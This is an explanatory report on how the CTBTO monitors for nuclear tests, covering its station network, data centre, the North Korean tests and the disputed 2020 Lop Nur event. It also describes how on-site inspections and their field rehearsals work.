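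Nobody could have known these numbers in advance, because the declarations were meant to produce them. The OPCW ended 1997 with 36.1 million guilders of its 88.8 million budget unspent, partly because it had no past figures to plan from, and partly because members paid late and it put off hiring and buying equipment. The inspectorate accounted for more than half of the surplus.

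## How did the test-ban commission build a worldwide monitoring network and data centre?

The test-ban commission had to start early on its data centre in Vienna and its monitoring network, whose 337 planned stations and laboratories are spread over 89 countries. Scientists working under the Conference on Disarmament had already set up a trial network called GSETT-3, which sent data to a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. The commission planned to receive software based on this trial free of charge and to move the prototype's work to Vienna in stages.

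### Four ways to detect an explosion

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, including those from underground explosions. Fifty primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, while 120 auxiliary stations send it on request. More than 30 of the stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to more than 40 kilometres (Kitov 2026, *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake*). Combining the sensors' recordings suppresses random noise. In theory the gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 25 can pick out a signal about five times weaker than a single sensor could.

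Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Six of them use underwater microphones, and five use seismometers on land to record the vibrations when the sound reaches the coast. Eleven stations are enough for the whole world because sound travels very efficiently through a layer of seawater about a kilometre down, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*.

The 60 infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low in frequency for people to hear. Explosions in the atmosphere produce such waves, but so do volcanoes and earthquakes.

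The 80 radionuclide stations draw air through filters and measure the radioactivity of the particles they catch. Forty should also be able to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground test even when particles stay trapped. Radioactive traces can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2015). The 16 laboratories analyse samples that need a second look.

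### From coordinates to a working station

The treaty lists a location for every station. Infrasound station IS54, at a US research base on the Antarctic Peninsula, sent its first data nearly three decades after its coordinates were set, according to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.

Work on a station normally starts with a site survey, in which engineers look for the best spot near the listed coordinates. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) proposed 55 surveys for the first year. It put the average cost of a survey at $30,000 for an infrasound station and $50,000 for a radionuclide station, but a hydroacoustic survey in the remote Crozet Islands would cost $400,000. The planners left difficult and expensive sites for later. That may explain why IS54 came near the end, but it hardly explains why the station took until 2026.

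The commission also needs an agreement with the host state. Among other things, this exempts equipment from taxes and customs duties, which matters because the commission delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025. Until a formal agreement is in place, the commission can work under a simple exchange of letters. In July 2001 the CTBTO reported 17 agreements, 10 of them in force. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one and 42 were in force, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 1997 plan listed Dimbokro in Côte d'Ivoire for an early survey, but the CTBTO did not announce a formal agreement for the stations there until March 2026.

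Engineers from the University of Alaska Fairbanks and one from the CTBTO installed IS54 early in 2026. They reached the base in a 24-metre sailing boat and had 20 days to finish. The station has four sites, each with hoses that fan out over the rock to reduce wind noise. Because fuel was hard to deliver, the team chose solar panels and batteries, and designed the station to run on half the power that other sites in the network use, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

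The commission considers a station installed when its equipment is complete and testing can start. Before certifying the station, the commission checks that it meets every technical specification and performs reliably. The station also needs a direct link to Vienna and a device that authenticates its data. Station IS54 began sending data in March 2026, and the commission certified it on 5 October.

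Under Article IV of the treaty, states own and operate the stations they are responsible for, while the secretariat supervises the network. States usually leave daily operation to a scientific institution. The Alaskan university, for example, runs IS54 and 21 other stations. By August 2025, the commission had contracts with the operators of 170 certified stations and noble gas systems, according to the CTBTO. Auxiliary seismic stations are an exception, because their host states must pay to run them.

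### Trusting data from a state's own station

A state that runs a station might want to hide a test, so in 1997 Working Group B, the commission's verification group, recommended authenticating all the data. A device at the station adds a digital signature, which lets the data centre check where the data came from and whether anyone altered it on the way.

A signature cannot show that the sensor was measuring properly. Someone could move the sensor or create vibrations next to it, and the device would still sign the misleading data. The working group's answer was to compare the data with those from other stations in the region. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* also describes overlapping coverage as protection against tampering. To hide an event this way, a state would have to tamper with stations in other countries too, which is much harder than tampering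 with its own.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

Waves from a small underground shock reach several primary stations within minutes. The stations send their signed recordings to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land links. In 2025 this network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent. The CTBTO blames most of the shortfall on power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and puts availability at 99.6 per cent without them.

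A program at the data centre first processes each station's data separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a very short period with its average over a longer preceding period. If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, the program registers a detection and records the signal's arrival time, amplitude, direction and apparent speed.

A second program tries to match detections from different stations to a common source. It searches for a place and time that would explain them all, and produces three successive lists of possible events:

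- After one hour, the first list uses data from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The computer then requests recordings from suitable auxiliary stations.
- After four hours, the second list adds those recordings and infrasound data.
- After six hours, the third list adds data that arrived late.

These timings come from CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. No one has yet reviewed the events on the lists at this point, and many are false. Detections from unrelated tremors can happen to fit a single source that never existed. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that experts rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events in the seismic data it examined.

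The same paper gives one reason the experts do better. The automatic matching considers only the stations that detected something, while a human analyst also asks which stations should have detected the event but did not. If a sensitive station close to the supposed source recorded nothing, the event is probably false.

After analysts correct the third list, an event needs enough evidence to enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the centre's main product for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. Kitov sets out the scoring rules. The arrival time of the first wave at a station counts for 1.0. At an array, the wave's direction and apparent speed add 0.4 each. The minimum is three primary stations, two of them arrays with all three measurements and one with only an arrival time, which gives 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 4.6.

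The threshold keeps weak guesses out of the bulletin, but it also excludes some real events that too few stations recorded. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) gives the totals from June 1999 to May 2023. The programs listed 1,270,000 events, analysts listed 945,000, and 760,000 met the criteria for the reviewed bulletin. The bulletin therefore averaged about 87 events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes and other events unrelated to nuclear testing.

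Human review is therefore the bottleneck. According to Kitov, the magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 produced so many aftershocks and overlapping signals that normal review became impossible. In 2025 Working Group B approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, to produce the initial list of events for analysts to review. If it lists fewer false events, analysts will have more time for the doubtful ones, but they will still have to review the results.

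Radioactivity data are processed separately. The stations send spectra, which show how much radiation a sample emits at each energy. Analysts use these spectra to identify the radioactive substances in the sample. Weather models can then help trace the air back to where it came from.

States receive the results through national data centres, which are usually their own scientific institutions. These centres can download the bulletins and the original recordings, and the CTBTO gives them software to analyse both. In 2000 the international centre sent out 600 gigabytes of continuous data. By 2025 it was distributing about 14 terabytes of data and products a year. Some signatories lacked the means to use this material, so since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national centre.

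### Why states draw the conclusions

The data centre can report where and when an event happened and how large it was, and screen out events that appear to have natural or non-nuclear causes. It does not decide whether a state has broken the treaty. The CTBTO wrote in a 2001 background document that member states "have the final responsibility for analysing the data".

The secretariat leaves it to states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, for practical reasons. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large chemical explosion can produce similar waves. Governments may also have satellite images, intelligence or recordings from their own seismic stations, which the treaty lets them use. If the secretariat accused a state of testing, it would be accusing one of the states that pay for it and supply its data, and other states might then trust its technical work less.

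Governments with many experts can judge an event for themselves, but others may have to rely on what those governments tell them. Giving every signatory the original data reduces this problem, but only for states with people who can interpret it.

### The timetable of 1997

The plan for the data centre had seven phases, starting on 1 April 1997. The first five covered design, installation and increasingly realistic tests. In the sixth, the commission would formally validate and accept the centre. In the seventh, the centre would stay ready until the treaty entered into force. The planners expected the first six phases to take 21 to 34 months, so the centre would be ready by February 2000 at the latest.

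The centre did start distributing data and bulletins that month, but with the second of four planned versions of its software. It installed the third version, for full-scale testing, in May 2001, about two years later than even the slowest schedule in the plan. In 2025 the centre had still not completed the sixth phase, and experts were again revising the plan for the acceptance test.

A two-year delay is unremarkable for a project of this size. The much longer delay in accepting the system probably has more to do with the treaty. States do not need a formal certificate of readiness while the treaty is far from entering into force, and the centre can work without one. The network the centre depends on is also incomplete.

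Station construction began in the second half of 1997. By mid-2001, survey teams had visited 258 sites, but the commission had certified only 12 stations. Certification then sped up to an average of 16 facilities a year, reaching a total of 300 in 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* warned that the few remaining sites posed the hardest logistical and political problems. This proved right, as the commission certified only seven more by the end of 2025, bringing the total to 307 out of 337. Infrasound station IS54 should bring it to 308, if nothing else has changed.

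The original cost estimate was much too low for the system as it now exists. In 1997 Working Group B estimated that equipment and installation for the monitoring network would cost a little over $100 million. By 2025 the commission had budgeted about $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one includes inflation and many years of replacements, but a commission that lasts for decades has to pay for those too.

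### How well the network works

The CTBTO publishes data availability, roughly the share of the expected data that it actually receives from certified stations:

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Average data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
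| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide stations (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Noble gas systems at radionuclide stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 | Not applicable |

The University of Alaska Fairbanks puts the requirement for a station at 98 per cent. The infrasound network nearly met that in 2024, but the seismic and hydroacoustic networks were well below it. Because the stations' coverage overlaps, the network can often work without one, though it will probably be less sensitive in that station's region.

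Certification is therefore a poor guide to whether a station is working on a given day. The commission finished building its hydroacoustic network in 2017, but a cable at the Diego Garcia station later needed repair. In 2026, CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced that the network had full coverage for the first time.

The CTBTO checks the accuracy of laboratories' analyses every year in proficiency tests, with separate exercises for particles and for xenon. In 2025 it also completed assessments of laboratories in France, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fourteen laboratories are certified for particles, but only five for noble gases.

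The CTBTO says the laboratories continue to produce good results, but its 2025 reports to governments give no scores, so the claim is hard for outsiders to judge. The chemical weapons commission disclosed how many laboratories passed its tests and how many reported chemicals that were not present. This embarrassed some laboratories but was far more informative.

### What "provisional" means in practice

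The computers in Vienna have collected and processed data around the clock since at least 2001. Provisional operation differs from operation after entry into force mainly in the speed of human review. Once the treaty is in force, the centre should publish its reviewed bulletin within 48 hours. During provisional operation, its target was four to six days in 2001 and later ten days.

A slower bulletin needs fewer people on duty. Under the 1997 plan, analysts would review data only two or three days a week at first, then seven days a week for the full-scale tests. The data centre would have 85 staff when the commission accepted it and would add 38 about three months before entry into force, 15 of them in monitoring operations.

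This saves money, but it leaves the fast schedule largely untested over long periods. Recruiting the extra analysts may also take more than three months, since the data centre's training course lasted six months in 2001. The CTBTO does rehearse through experiments that outside experts evaluate. The latest, in 2024, had evaluators from six countries.

### Tsunami warnings and other uses

Nearly everything the monitoring network records is unrelated to nuclear tests, but the data has other uses. Global Issues' *CTBTO’s Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) explains that earthquake data can give coastal states more time to warn people about a tsunami, and that radioactivity measurements can help after a nuclear accident such as Fukushima. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements with the commission on data for tsunami warnings, most recently Cuba and Peru.

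Researchers also use the data to study whales, the climate and the monsoon. At the end of 2025, the commission had 28 active contracts that gave scientific institutions free access to selected data. Its conference that September drew more than 2,100 participants. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told The Astana Times that people wanted to use the data to study the soil, climate and seas, and to protect against natural disasters (*World Nears Record Nuclear Test Hiatus, Says CTBTO Head at Vienna Conference*).

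These uses give governments something in return for their contributions every year, even if nobody tests a weapon and the treaty never enters into force. They also help a science ministry or weather service argue for the commission's budget at home. It is harder to tell how many governments agreed to host a station because of them. A signatory can receive the data without hosting a station, so tsunami warning is a better reason to join and pay than to provide land for one.

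Hosts have more direct incentives. They can get new equipment, training for local operators and, for most types of station, money to run the station. Many of the seismic stations were used for earthquake research before they joined the network, and their owners could keep using them for it. This may matter more to a national seismological institute than the test ban does.

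## How has the provisional test-ban system performed in real cases?

The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The United States says China held a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network recorded two faint tremors at the time of the alleged test, but the CTBTO cannot tell what caused them.

### North Korea's six declared tests

In a statement (CTBTO, 2026), Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, cited the North Korean tests as evidence that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five hundred tonnes is roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

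North Korea's six nuclear tests were a fair trial of the network. North Korea chose the dates and sizes of the explosions, and the commission had to pick the explosions out from the dozens of earthquakes it lists every day. The network was incomplete throughout those years. North Korea declared each test, so anyone could compare the network's results with a known answer.

North Korea's tests were also easy cases for the system. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign-policy institute, points out that newer nuclear powers such as North Korea test partly to deter others. A government with that aim has little reason to muffle the explosion. North Korea also declared its tests, so seismologists didn't have to determine whether the explosions were nuclear, which is the hardest question for them to answer.

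A perfect score on declared tests doesn't account for undeclared ones, because a secret test that nobody knew about wouldn't be counted as a miss. Lars-Erik De Geer argued from traces of radioactivity that North Korea had held small tests in April and May 2010. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, searched five days of records from a station in northeastern China for matching signals. In 2026, Floyd still counted only the six declared tests.

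### An accusation and two replies

In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear testing. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said China was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the official text of the speech). He alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

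*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations as a CTBT signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns". DiNanno gave no time of day, magnitude or yield for the alleged 2020 test. He raised it just after explaining President Trump's October 2025 order to test US weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

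Floyd replied the same day. He said that on 22 June 2020 the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details that DiNanno had left out. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, which is part of the CTBTO's network and about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

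In another CTBTO (2026) statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18, and gave coordinates for both. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone.

Floyd also changed how he described the 500-tonne level. On 6 February he said it was the level the network could detect, but on 17 February he said it was the level at which the network could identify an event as consistent with a nuclear explosion. The later wording is more accurate, since the network had detected something much smaller.

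China denied the charge throughout. Its foreign ministry called it "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Yeaw was a little more careful when he addressed the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, calling the event "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

### What the seismic record can support

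An event of magnitude 2.75 is tiny compared with China's tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 according to *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column on earthquakes (Dengler, 2026). Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so even the weakest of those tests produced waves more than a hundred times larger.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal independently and published its analysis on 19 February. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces strong shear waves as well. The 2020 signal had strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR said that natural earthquakes can look like this too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR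 could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

SWP argues that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity would produce a pair of events like these, 12 seconds apart, and that neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts do. This seems too strong. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that earthquakes can also produce closely spaced jolts. The CTBTO's coordinates also put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity should collapse where the explosion made it. The coordinates could be well off for signals this weak, so they do not rule out a collapse, but they do not support the theory either.

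The recording that Yeaw showed in Geneva also contains an earlier signal, which the seismologist Steven Gibbons pointed out in a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. It arrives from a similar direction about ten seconds before the signal the US had lined up for comparison with earthquakes. If the later signal is the explosion, it is hard to see how the earlier one could be the collapse. Gibbons had not published a conclusion, and the US may have lined up the wrong signal.

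The sources also disagree on where the event took place. SWP places it beneath the test site. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) uses the CTBTO's coordinates to place it well over 100 kilometres away. NORSAR considered the location too uncertain to specify.

Other evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call this inconclusive because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might not be visible from above. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive traces from the event, which would be the most direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

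The US may know more than it has published. FDD's *China's Covert Test May Signal a Shift in Beijing's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cites a CNN report that US intelligence agencies had concluded the test was for developing a new generation of weapons. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was evidence beyond the seismic readings. On the public evidence alone, a muffled nuclear test, a chemical explosion of a few tonnes and a small earthquake all remain possible.

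### What the 500-tonne level means

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but the network can reliably identify only the larger ones. According to SWP, its designers aimed for a threshold of about 1,000 tonnes, so a threshold of 500 tonnes is better than planned. Smaller explosions can still be useful for weapons work. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that explosions below 100 tonnes could be used for safety tests and some simple low-yield designs, and that those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve more advanced designs.

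The 500-tonne figure applies to an explosion set off directly against rock. How much a cavity changes that figure depends on its shape and the surrounding rock. SWP reports that the State Department estimates the apparent yield of the 2020 event at 10 tonnes, and Osugi reports that NORSAR's range is 3 to 15 tonnes. The table shows the actual yields that could have produced a 10-tonne signal. The figures for rock and salt are the academy's, and the range for tunnels is based on chemical explosions and comes from Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

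| Where the explosion takes place | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield behind a 10-tonne signal |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against rock | None | 10 tonnes |
| Long cavity, similar to a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in a salt dome | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tonnes |

SWP treats a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted experiments are much weaker. But this argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China used a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test.

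A state could in principle set off much more than 500 tonnes and stay below the level, but it would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing. Kitov gives a cavity radius of about 20 metres for a 1,000-tonne explosion. He adds that radioactive material can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, which would reveal the test even if the seismic signal did not. Salt holds the material in better. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur is suitable for muffled tests because of its salt lake, but Liang notes that China held its earlier tests there in granite and other rock. The state would also have to guess how well the cavity would muffle the explosion, and if it guessed too high, the test would appear in the CTBTO's bulletin.

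The level also varies from place to place. A region with many stations nearby, especially arrays, is easier to monitor than one with few, and frequent earthquakes make monitoring harder. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) describes research in which natural tremors could hide the signal of a small blast, with a buried explosion of 1.7 tons as the test case.

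Kitov estimates that the data centre's reviewed list for the region around Lop Nur is complete only down to about magnitude 4. For 22 June 2020, the list had only one event in the area he studied, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 GMT. This is evidently the magnitude 4.1 earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in US records and dismissed as too far from the test site. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test, so it was not the event Yeaw described. The reviewed list requires three stations, so an event recorded well at only one normally cannot enter it. That may be why Floyd's first answer did not mention the two tremors.

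Analysts can find much smaller events if they have a recording of a similar one from the same place. They use the old recording as a template and search the data for waves of the same shape, even where noise nearly hides them. Kitov says this can lower the detection level about tenfold. He tried it on data from 21 to 23 June 2020, and a computer found 30 probable events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining or other industrial work. When he wrote, he did not know the time of the alleged test, and analysts had not yet checked the events.

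The method works best at a known test site. Dando, Dichiarante and colleagues used templates from North Korea's nuclear tests, a 2017 collapse and local earthquakes to find almost 200 events near the country's test site (*Investigating the seismicity around the DPRK test site*). Liang cites an estimate that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes at such sites. But a template only detects events within a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres of the original, so a state could evade the method by testing somewhere new. Detecting a small event also does not show what caused it.

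### How both sides used the CTBTO

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement of 6 February "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The statement did not show this, because Floyd also said in it that the network's detection capability began at about 500 tonnes.

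The US government relied on the network's data more than on Floyd's words. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* pointed out that the government's public case rested on a station that exists because of a treaty the Trump administration has opposed. On the American side, it was newspapers that stretched Floyd's words. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had "confirmed that the blast was detected", although he had confirmed only two seismic events of unknown cause. The Washington Post opinion article *Reports of nuclear tests in China show Trump is right to act* correctly called the CTBTO's findings consistent with the US view that China was testing secretly, but they were equally consistent with an earthquake.

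Critics of the CTBTO have a serious case. The treaty bans all tests, so its monitor needs to catch small ones, but the CTBTO has said publicly roughly how small a test must be to escape identification. When a major power made a specific accusation, the organization could not settle it, and both sides carried on as before. Its first statement also sounded much more definite than its second. If the cause of the tremors was unknown on 17 February, it is hard to see how analysts could have known on 6 February that nothing on the day in question was consistent with a nuclear test. Osugi finds the change unexplained and wonders whether US officials were in touch with the secretariat between the two statements.

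Defenders can reply that the network did more than it was built to do. It recorded an event far below its design level, in a region where it has few good recordings, and the data allowed outsiders to check the US claim. NORSAR reached the same conclusion as Floyd from its own analysis. China could have dismissed the CTBTO as a tool of Washington if Floyd had endorsed the US claim, and a single piece of declassified intelligence might have proved him wrong if he had cleared China.

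The defenders seem to have the stronger case. SWP is more suspicious of China than most, while the Arms Control Association campaigns for the treaty, yet both accept the CTBTO's data and call the available evidence inconclusive. The damage came from Floyd's first statement. Candor helps more before an accuser produces the details than after, and Floyd could have avoided most of the damage by saying on 6 February that the network might well have missed or failed to identify a test of the size DiNanno described, and by publishing the small events as soon as analysts had found them.

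### Settling the question without a treaty in force

Floyd said in both statements that the treaty provides ways to deal with smaller explosions, but that states can use them only after it enters into force. Osugi identifies three of these: formal requests for clarification, on-site inspections, and voluntary notices of large chemical explosions. Either government could have used the first two if both had been parties. The voluntary notices cover only explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so they would not have explained a blast of 3 to 15 tonnes.

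Meanwhile, states can volunteer information. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake administration surely has seismometer recordings that could settle the matter, and urged China to share them. But a 2020 State Department report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

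Visits to former test sites would go further. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, recalls in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that civil society experts proposed confidence-building measures at these sites in 2005, and that some states dismissed the idea as premature. The Biden administration later invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the US test site in Nevada. China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

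Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and Russia's site at Novaya Zemlya. They also want the five powers to agree on what counts as a nuclear test. If the US insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allows very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, with monitoring. Such an agreement would match the rules to what the network can identify, but it would give up the total ban and legalize the kind of test that the US accuses China of hiding.

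A visit could rule out some suspicions, but it could not prove that nothing had happened elsewhere on the site, because the host can limit what visitors see. A government that repeatedly refuses visits gives others a reason to doubt it, but hardly the "strong grounds" for a finding of guilt that SWP sees in continued Chinese silence.

In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US and China had been holding quiet talks about China's arsenal amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban. On 30 September, the US set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation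 By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled explosion China allegedly used.

A week later, news outlets reported that the US and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites CNN as saying that China had first raised the idea in meetings with US officials that year, and that the two sides had discussed visits to US national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) reports that the US was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, and that Trump and Xi did not discuss the subject when they met in September.

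China's foreign ministry then denied that any such discussions were under way (Feshchuk, 2026, *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты*). Laboratory visits might build some trust between the two governments, but they would reveal little about what happened near Lop Nur in June 2020.

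## How do inspectors practise when no state has yet granted a right to inspect?

An inspection near Lop Nur in the summer of 2020 might have settled questions that the seismic record could not, but nobody had the right to order one. Until the CTBT enters into force, the commission can only rehearse inspections, on land lent by a willing government, with experts playing both the inspectors and the inspected state. It has held three full-scale rehearsals, called integrated field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

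### The rules of a real inspection

Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), an inspection may only clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and gather facts that might identify who was responsible. Any party can request one. It must give the place and time of the suspicious event, with margins of error, and the data behind its suspicion. That data can come from the monitoring network, the state's own satellites and sensors, or both. The requesting state also proposes the search area, which may be up to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres in any direction.

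The request starts a tight timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The director-general passes the request to the accused state, which has 72 hours to answer a call for an explanation |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes, and at least 30 of its 51 members must approve |
| 6 days after the request | The team arrives in the country |
| 72 hours after arrival | The team starts work in the search area |
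| 25 days after approval | The team sends a progress report to the council |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the council extends it by up to 70 days |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. Once inspectors are in the country and have submitted their progress report, the council needs a majority of all its members, at least 26, to stop the inspection. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

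The deadlines are short because the evidence disappears. Inspectors look for radioactive gases that an underground explosion produces, mainly xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, and argon-37, which takes 35 days. A team that starts work on the last permitted day, nine days after the request, would find about 30 per cent of the xenon-133 present at the time of the request. After 60 days, almost no xenon-133 would be left, but about 30 per cent of the argon-37 would remain.

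For the first 25 days inspectors may take photographs, measure radiation, and sample soil, water and air. They also listen for aftershocks, which can occur as the cavity left by an explosion collapses. If the inspection continues, they may use ground-penetrating radar, send seismic waves into the ground, and map small variations in gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity to find buried cavities or cables. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote of the council.

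The team may have up to 40 members in the country, or more during drilling. None may come from the accusing or the accused state. The director-general picks them from a roster of trained experts, because inspections would be too rare to justify a permanent inspectorate. A state can reject names on the roster in advance, but not after it learns that an inspection is coming.

### What the host may hide

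A government with a nuclear test site probably has other secrets there. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, under which the host may shield things unrelated to the inspection but must still let inspectors do their work. The host can cover equipment, or limit a radiation measurement to showing whether relevant substances are present. It can also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, with a combined area of up to 50 square kilometres, or 5 per cent of the largest possible search area.

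Inspectors may work up to the boundary of a restricted site and look in. To enter, they must show credibly that they cannot do the job from outside, and even then only some of them may go in, for specific tasks. The host makes the final decision on access, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way, and it may not use these rules to conceal a violation.

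Inspectors cannot force their way in, but their report must describe how much access the host gave. A state that had broken the treaty could therefore keep them away from the decisive evidence if it was willing to look guilty.

### Staging an inspection by consent

An exercise starts when a government offers its territory. Experts from several signatories then write a scenario in which the CTBT is in force and one fictional state accuses another of nuclear testing. They choose sites and plant evidence there. Summers and Bramnik, who both work on inspections at the CTBTO, explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the experts also prepare "injects", events that the organisers can introduce to speed up, disturb or steer the inspection.

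The signatories nominate surrogate inspectors, because they can designate real ones only after the treaty enters into force. Another group plays the accused government. A control team keeps the action within the scenario, and evaluators, some of them from outside the organization, observe and report. In Jordan each group had its own colour, with light blue for inspectors and red for the accused.

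Most of the figures below come from Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, Mackby's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015), and Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

| | Kazakhstan | Jordan | Namibia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–24 September 2008 | 3 November–9 December 2014 | 10 October–20 November 2026 |
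| People | About 200 | Over 200 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Inspection techniques used | 10 | 15 of 17 | Not yet published |
| Time for the inspection itself | 23 days | 30 days | Not yet published |

### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 340 underground nuclear tests. In the scenario, a tremor of magnitude 4.05 struck the fictional state of Arcania, which called it an earthquake. Its rival Fiducia suspected a nuclear test and requested an inspection.

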